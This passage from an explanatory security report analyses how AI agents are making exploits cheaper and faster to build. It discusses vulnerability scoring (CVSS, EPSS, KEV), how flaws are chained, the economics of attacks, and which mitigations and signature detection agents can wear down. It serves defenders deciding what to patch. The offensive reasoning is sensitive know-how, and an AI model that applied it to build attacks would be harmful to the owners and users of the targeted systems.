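These averages use a fixed disclosure date, but information about a flaw often spreads earlier. Open-source projects usually rely on an embargo, a period when the few people who know about a flaw prepare the fix in private. Leaks during that period give attackers a head start.

In October 2026 this happened with a major flaw that AI had discovered in PHP, the programming language behind many websites. *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster* (Booth, 2026) reports that details leaked online while security researchers were racing to patch the flaw, and that attempts to exploit it surged. A surge in attempts doesn't necessarily mean a surge in break-ins, because attackers often try an exploit on every server they can find, as UAT-10147 did. Still, the leak spared attackers the work of finding the flaw themselves.

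An attacker may need even less information than a leak reveals. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anil Madhavapeddy, a programmer who had heard roughly what an unpatched flaw was about. His AI agents found a way to exploit it from that alone, and he concluded that he could have been using the exploit "well before the public patch was available".

A rumour helps because somebody else has already done part of the search. Small models did well on excerpts of FreeBSD's code for the same reason. A patch gives more precise information but arrives later. Commenting on the case, Willison argued that open-source projects need new procedures if a flaw can become an exploit this quickly.

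This was one success by an experienced programmer, so it does not show how often a rumour would be enough. But an attacker who acted on a rumour before the patch came out would add a zero-day to Google Threat Intelligence Group's count without having discovered anything independently. The count could therefore rise because attackers had become better at following up on other people's discoveries.

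## How difficulty and severity affect the threat

Attackers exploited about one in 431 of the vulnerabilities disclosed in the first eight months of 2026. No security team can examine 10,000 new vulnerabilities a month, so defenders have to guess which ones attackers will exploit. Three public measures help them guess, but none records whether an attack is original.

### Severity, likelihood and known exploitation

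The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. FIRST, a non-profit organisation that supports incident response teams, maintains it. The base score adds the damage an attacker could do to the ease of using the flaw. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives the formula. For a harmful flaw whose effects stay within the system that contains it, the formula is

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

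Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Base score = Impact + Exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

C, I and A measure the loss of confidentiality (the attacker can read data), integrity (the attacker can change it) and availability (the attacker can block access to it). Each is 0 for no loss, 0.22 for a low loss and 0.56 for a high loss. The other four values describe where the attacker must be (attack vector), whether the attack needs special conditions (attack complexity), what account the attacker needs (privileges required) and whether a victim has to do something, such as open a file (user interaction).

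The table shows the score calculation for a flaw that gives a remote attacker full control, first when the attack requires no login and then when it requires a basic one.

| | No login needed | Basic login needed |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector: network | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity: low | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Privileges required | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| User interaction: none | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Exploitability | 3.89 | 2.84 |
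| Impact, with C, I and A all 0.56 | 5.87 | 5.87 |
| Sum | 9.76 | 8.71 |
| Base score | 9.8 | 8.8 |

The login requirement lowers the score by one point. It may make no difference on a website where anyone can register, or it may stop nearly every attacker on an internal system with five users.

The formula barely accounts for the work of writing an exploit. Attack complexity has two values, and changing it from low to high lowers the score from 9.8 to 8.1. An analyst can choose "high" if the attacker has to overcome advanced mitigations, but the score falls by the same amount whether this takes an afternoon or six months. The analyst also assumes that the attacker has already found the flaw. An optional adjustment covers whether exploit code exists, but lowers the score by 9 percent at most. AI could therefore reduce the work of writing an exploit a hundredfold without changing the flaw's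 base score.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), also from FIRST, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), its inputs include the flaw's age, the software's maker, online mentions and public exploit code. EPSS does not estimate the harm an attack would do or account for an organisation's own defences. CMS, a US government health agency, explains that the estimate covers any observed attempt, so it includes failed attacks but not successful ones that nobody notices. *FORGE* (2026), a paper on automated exploitation, adds that EPSS uses the existence of exploit code as evidence without checking whether the code works.

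The US cybersecurity agency CISA maintains the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV), which lists flaws that attackers have already used. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for a listing: a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy, such as an update. Ease of exploitation is not a condition. An attempt against a decoy computer counts as exploitation, but a researcher's demonstration does not.

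The catalogue is short compared with what attackers try. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) mentions evidence of about 12,000 vulnerabilities exploited every month. Most of those are probably old flaws, and many of the attempts may have failed. CISA designed the catalogue to be selective so that agencies would not spend time on thousands of flaws that attackers might never use.

In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) tested how well the two scores predict which flaws will join the catalogue. For 38,368 flaws published between March and December 2025, they reconstructed the scores each had 30 days after publication and selected the top 5 percent by each score. Forty of the flaws joined the catalogue in the following 180 days. The EPSS selection included 16 of them and the CVSS selection five, while a random selection of the same size would have included two on average.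 Another 21 were in neither group. For flaws published in early 2026, the CVSS selection included four of 11 and the EPSS selection three, which is too few to show a difference.

CVSS did badly partly because so many flaws have the same score. Of the 1,919 places on its 2025 list, 1,678 went to flaws tied at 9.8, which the researchers ranked by publication date. Even with the best possible choice among the tied flaws, the list would have included only nine of the 40.

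The test left out 92 flaws that were already in the catalogue by day 30, more than twice as many as were added over the next six months. It therefore shows little about the flaws attackers exploit fastest, where AI-written exploits might matter most. It also used an older version of EPSS. In Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, the developers rate the current version, released in June 2026, as 23 percent better. But a model fitted to past attacks may adapt slowly if AI changes which flaws are worth attacking.

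In June 2026, CISA stopped requiring US federal agencies to use CVSS to decide what to patch first. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*, lists the four factors that replaced it:

- whether outsiders can reach the system
- whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue
- whether an attacker can automate every step of the exploit
- whether success gives partial or total control

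The most dangerous combinations of the four factors have a three-day deadline, and the agency must also check whether somebody has already broken in. *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (Satter, 2026) reports that CISA set the short deadline partly because attackers use AI. Better models change the automation factor most directly, since a step that needed a person last year may not need one now.

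### How minor flaws become a serious attack

CVSS, EPSS and the catalogue all treat flaws one at a time. FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) includes some advice on scoring chains of flaws, though not as a formal part of CVSS. An analyst may combine the easiest access that any flaw in the chain offers with the worst damage that any of them does.

FIRST gives an example of two flaws that can be chained. One, which scores 6.3, lets a remote attacker run code with limited effects if a user takes some action. The other, which scores 7.8, gives full control but requires an account on the machine. The remote flaw provides the access that the local one needs, so the two together score 8.8.

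This method can still underrate a chain of minor flaws, because it counts only the damage each flaw can do alone. Suppose one flaw reveals a few bytes of memory to any remote visitor, and another lets the visitor change a few bytes, which has little effect without the right address. Each scores 5.3, and FIRST's method gives 6.5 for the pair. But if the leaked bytes reveal the address, and changing the value there gives the visitor control of the program, the chain does the same damage as the 9.8 flaw in the table.

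A defender who sorts flaws by score will not find that chain, because finding it requires considering flaws in combination. A backlog of 100 flaws contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Most of these are no use to an attacker, and checking them is tedious, but an agent can do it cheaply. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both reported that models had built severe attacks from flaws their staff would normally have given low priority.

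SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors internet threats, considers a flaw with a severity score of 9.8 in obscure software less dangerous in practice than a 6.5 that ransomware groups are combining with other flaws in their attacks. deSouza (2026) goes further in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, arguing that the practical difference between a remote code execution flaw and a seemingly harmless local one is "rapidly disappearing".

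An attacker can't use a local flaw until they have access to the machine. All of Mythos Preview's successful Linux attacks, for example, began from an existing account. How dangerous a local flaw is depends roughly on how easily an attacker can get that access. It may be very dangerous where stolen passwords are easy to buy, but a company can also stop the attack by fixing any one of the weaknesses it relies on.

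### Difficulty as a cost

For an attacker who wants money, difficulty is mainly an expense. An exploit is worth building when

p × G > C

where p is the chance that it works, G is what the attacker gains if it does, and C is the cost of building it.

Suppose a specialist charges $5,000 a week, needs four weeks and has a 50 percent chance of success, while an agent costs $150 and has a 20 percent chance. The $150 is about what Heelan spent on the hardest QuickJS scenario, and the other figures are invented. The table shows the attacker's average profit from each target.

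| Target | Gain if the exploit works | Specialist | Agent | Agent, with $1,500 of later costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business software used worldwide | $1,000,000 | $480,000 | $199,850 | $199,550 |
| Software used by a few dozen regional firms | $30,000 | −$5,000 | $5,850 | $5,550 |
| Website plugin with a few hundred users | $2,000 | −$19,000 | $250 | −$50 |

The smallest gain worth pursuing is the cost of an attack divided by its chance of success, which is $40,000 for the specialist and $750 for the agent. The agent fails more often, but its lower threshold makes the regional software and the plugin worth attacking.

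*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) predicted this shift. Software with few users is usually less well protected, but attackers have mostly ignored it because each exploit reaches so few victims. Cheaper exploits remove much of the protection that obscurity gave, so a small company that runs a little-used program can no longer assume that nobody will attack it.

The specialist is still the better choice for a single attempt on the most valuable target. Ten runs of the agent would cost $1,500 and, if the runs were independent, have an 89 percent chance of at least one success. They probably aren't independent, because a model that can't produce the idea a target requires may fail every time. Original thinking therefore matters most against well-protected software with many users.

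How easily attackers can develop exploits also affects how freely they use them. Each use of a zero-day risks revealing it to defenders, who can then patch the flaw. A group that spent months on an exploit has good reason to save it for an important victim. deSouza expects groups that once guarded their zero-days to use them more often, and mass attacks and ransomware to rely on them too.

For many targets, $150 is a low estimate, because Heelan's agents worked on a small program and started with a flaw that another agent had already found. Xiao and colleagues paid about $2,000 for each working Windows exploit, and at that price the plugin would bring no profit even if the exploit were certain to work. An attacker who steals computing power, as some criminals have, avoids most of this cost.

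### Costs that remain after the exploit works

The table's last column includes $1,500 that the attacker pays only when the exploit works. If L stands for these later costs, the condition becomes

p × (G − L) > C

and the plugin is no longer worth attacking.

Part of L is the effort needed to gain access. An attacker with a browser exploit still has to get the victim to open a web page, and one with a local exploit needs an account. The attacker then has to avoid detection on a network where, as Heelan argued, an agent cannot practise without risk. Finally, someone has to make money from the break-in by negotiating a ransom or finding a buyer for the data. Much of this work must be repeated for each victim, so it matters most when each victim is worth little.

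AI may lower these costs too. In the six-hour password theft that Google described, agents fixed problems while the campaign was running. But attackers still have to sell or use the stolen passwords, and a large increase in stolen data could lower what buyers will pay.

*The AIpocalypse* predicts that AI will destroy the market for exploits by making them a cheap commodity. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026), however, points out that a bug, a demonstration that triggers it and a complete exploit chain are different products with different buyers and prices. It adds that the price of a finished chain need not fall to the cost of running a model, because the buyer also pays for reliability and for someone to adapt the chain when the target changes.

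The two predictions may apply to different parts of the market. Simple exploits for published flaws are already cheap to make. Less public evidence exists on the cost of complete exploit chains against hardened targets, since OpenAI did not publish what GPT-6 Astra's browser escape cost. The savings on a single important target may matter little to a spy agency, but it could now afford to attack many more.

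### Is an AI-written exploit still just an exploit?

Exploits that are easier to produce would matter less if existing defences stopped them as well as before. Michele Campobasso, a researcher at the security company Forescout, argued in July 2025 that existing defences would do so. *AI-driven cyberattacks remain rare as models show key flaws* (Harme, 2025) quotes Campobasso as saying that "An AI-generated exploit is still just an exploit". Defenders can detect it, block it or patch the flaw. Forescout had just tested dozens of models, and none could complete every stage of exploit development. That result is long out of date, but Campobasso's argument does not depend on the models being weak.

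Heelan's agents wrote more than 40 different exploits for one flaw in QuickJS, and a single correct patch would stop all of them. But many organisations are slow to install patches. Heaton (2026), in *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it*, cites figures connected with Verizon's 2026 breach report that say organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws in the KEV catalogue in 2025. Tenable, a security company, gives the previous year's share as 38 percent. The median time to patch rose from 32 days to 43, while CISA's new deadline for the most dangerous flaws is three days.

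Detection is less secure because many tools look for a signature, a recognisable pattern in an attacker's files or traffic. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) explain that conventional automated attacks repeat the same steps on every machine, so one shared signature can stop them all. They expect agents to vary their code and tactics, which would make signatures harder to write and useful for less time. For example, a signature for one of Heelan's 40 exploits might miss the other 39.

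Detection rules that look for behaviour should last longer, since a thief still has to get the data out. But Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that an agent could analyse files on the victim's machine and send out only the valuable ones. These are forecasts, and Irregular's tests found almost no improvement in evasion between two recent OpenAI models. Campobasso's argument therefore holds for patches that people install but only partly for detection.

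### Which mitigations depend on tedium

Mathias Payer, who helped develop the six-step model of memory attacks, takes the opposite position. In *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, he argues that agents "render tedious mitigations useless" because they can keep improving an exploit on their own. This depends on whether a mitigation only adds work for the attacker or makes some attacks impossible.

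Address randomisation can slow an attack or stop it, depending on how many bits of an address the attacker has to guess. With 8 unknown bits there are 2^8, or 256, possibilities, and an AI agent can work through them. With 28 there are about 268 million, and if each wrong guess crashes a live server, its owners will notice long before the agent succeeds.

If data is non-executable, the processor will not run code hidden in an overlong user name, however many times an attacker tries. Mozilla's locked prototypes had a similar effect in Firefox, where agents repeatedly tried a blocked escape route and failed. But closing one route may leave others open. The shadow stack in Heelan's hardest scenario ruled out return-oriented programming, but GPT-5.2 used the exit handler instead. Searching for such alternatives is also tedious work that agents can do, so they weaken even strong mitigations that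 cover only some of the routes.

Test results suggest that calling the protections "useless" was an exaggeration in spring 2026. Fewer than a third of Mythos Preview's successful ExploitGym exploits still worked when researchers turned the protections on. By September, GPT-6 Astra could exploit every flaw in ExploitBench with protections on, but it did much worse on OpenAI's newer test set.

Those scores do not show whether an agent ran out of time or failed because a mitigation made the attack impossible. Larger budgets would help to separate the two. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the newer flaws roughly doubled when OpenAI loosened the limits, so the limits had caused some of the earlier failures. If a score stops rising however large the budget, either the mitigation has made the attack impossible or the model cannot produce the necessary idea.

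### When novelty raises the threat

A new attack is more dangerous than an old one if it gets past a patch, detection rule or mitigation that would have stopped the old one. An original attack does not necessarily do this. The lattice attack is highly original but does not threaten current encryption in practice. The zero-day that Google reported in May 2026 came from an old kind of mistake, but it had no patch. Conventional scanners also tend to miss such flaws, and memory protections do not apply to them.

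The four grades of novelty pose different problems for defenders. A new instance has no patch at first, but existing mitigations may still block it. Defenders can stop a new chain by repairing one link. A new technique can weaken a mitigation on every system that relies on it, as return-oriented programming did with non-executable data, and patching one program does not protect the others. There may be no scanner that can detect a new class, but an existing fix sometimes works. For example, switching to HTTP/2 between servers protects against Kettle's new triggers as well as the older ones.

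The benefit to the attacker also depends on how many systems remain open to old attacks. Suppose a share u of the computers running a program lack the patch for a known flaw. A new flaw of equal severity that affects every copy exposes 1/u times as many machines, which is 2.5 times as many if 40 percent are unpatched and 50 times as many if 2 percent are.

Novel attacks are less valuable to attackers when organisations patch slowly, because known vulnerabilities (n-days) still work. A criminal who will accept any victim can do well with n-days, but a spy who needs to enter one fully patched organisation cannot use them and may have to find a zero-day or steal a password.

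None of the three public measures helps at the start of such an attack. EPSS and the KEV catalogue cover only flaws with CVE numbers, and an analyst using CVSS would give a new technique the same score as an old one that did the same damage under the same conditions. Until a patch exists, defenders need protections that work without recognising the method. deSouza recommends dividing networks into separate parts, so that an intruder who uses a zero-day on one device cannot easily reach the others.
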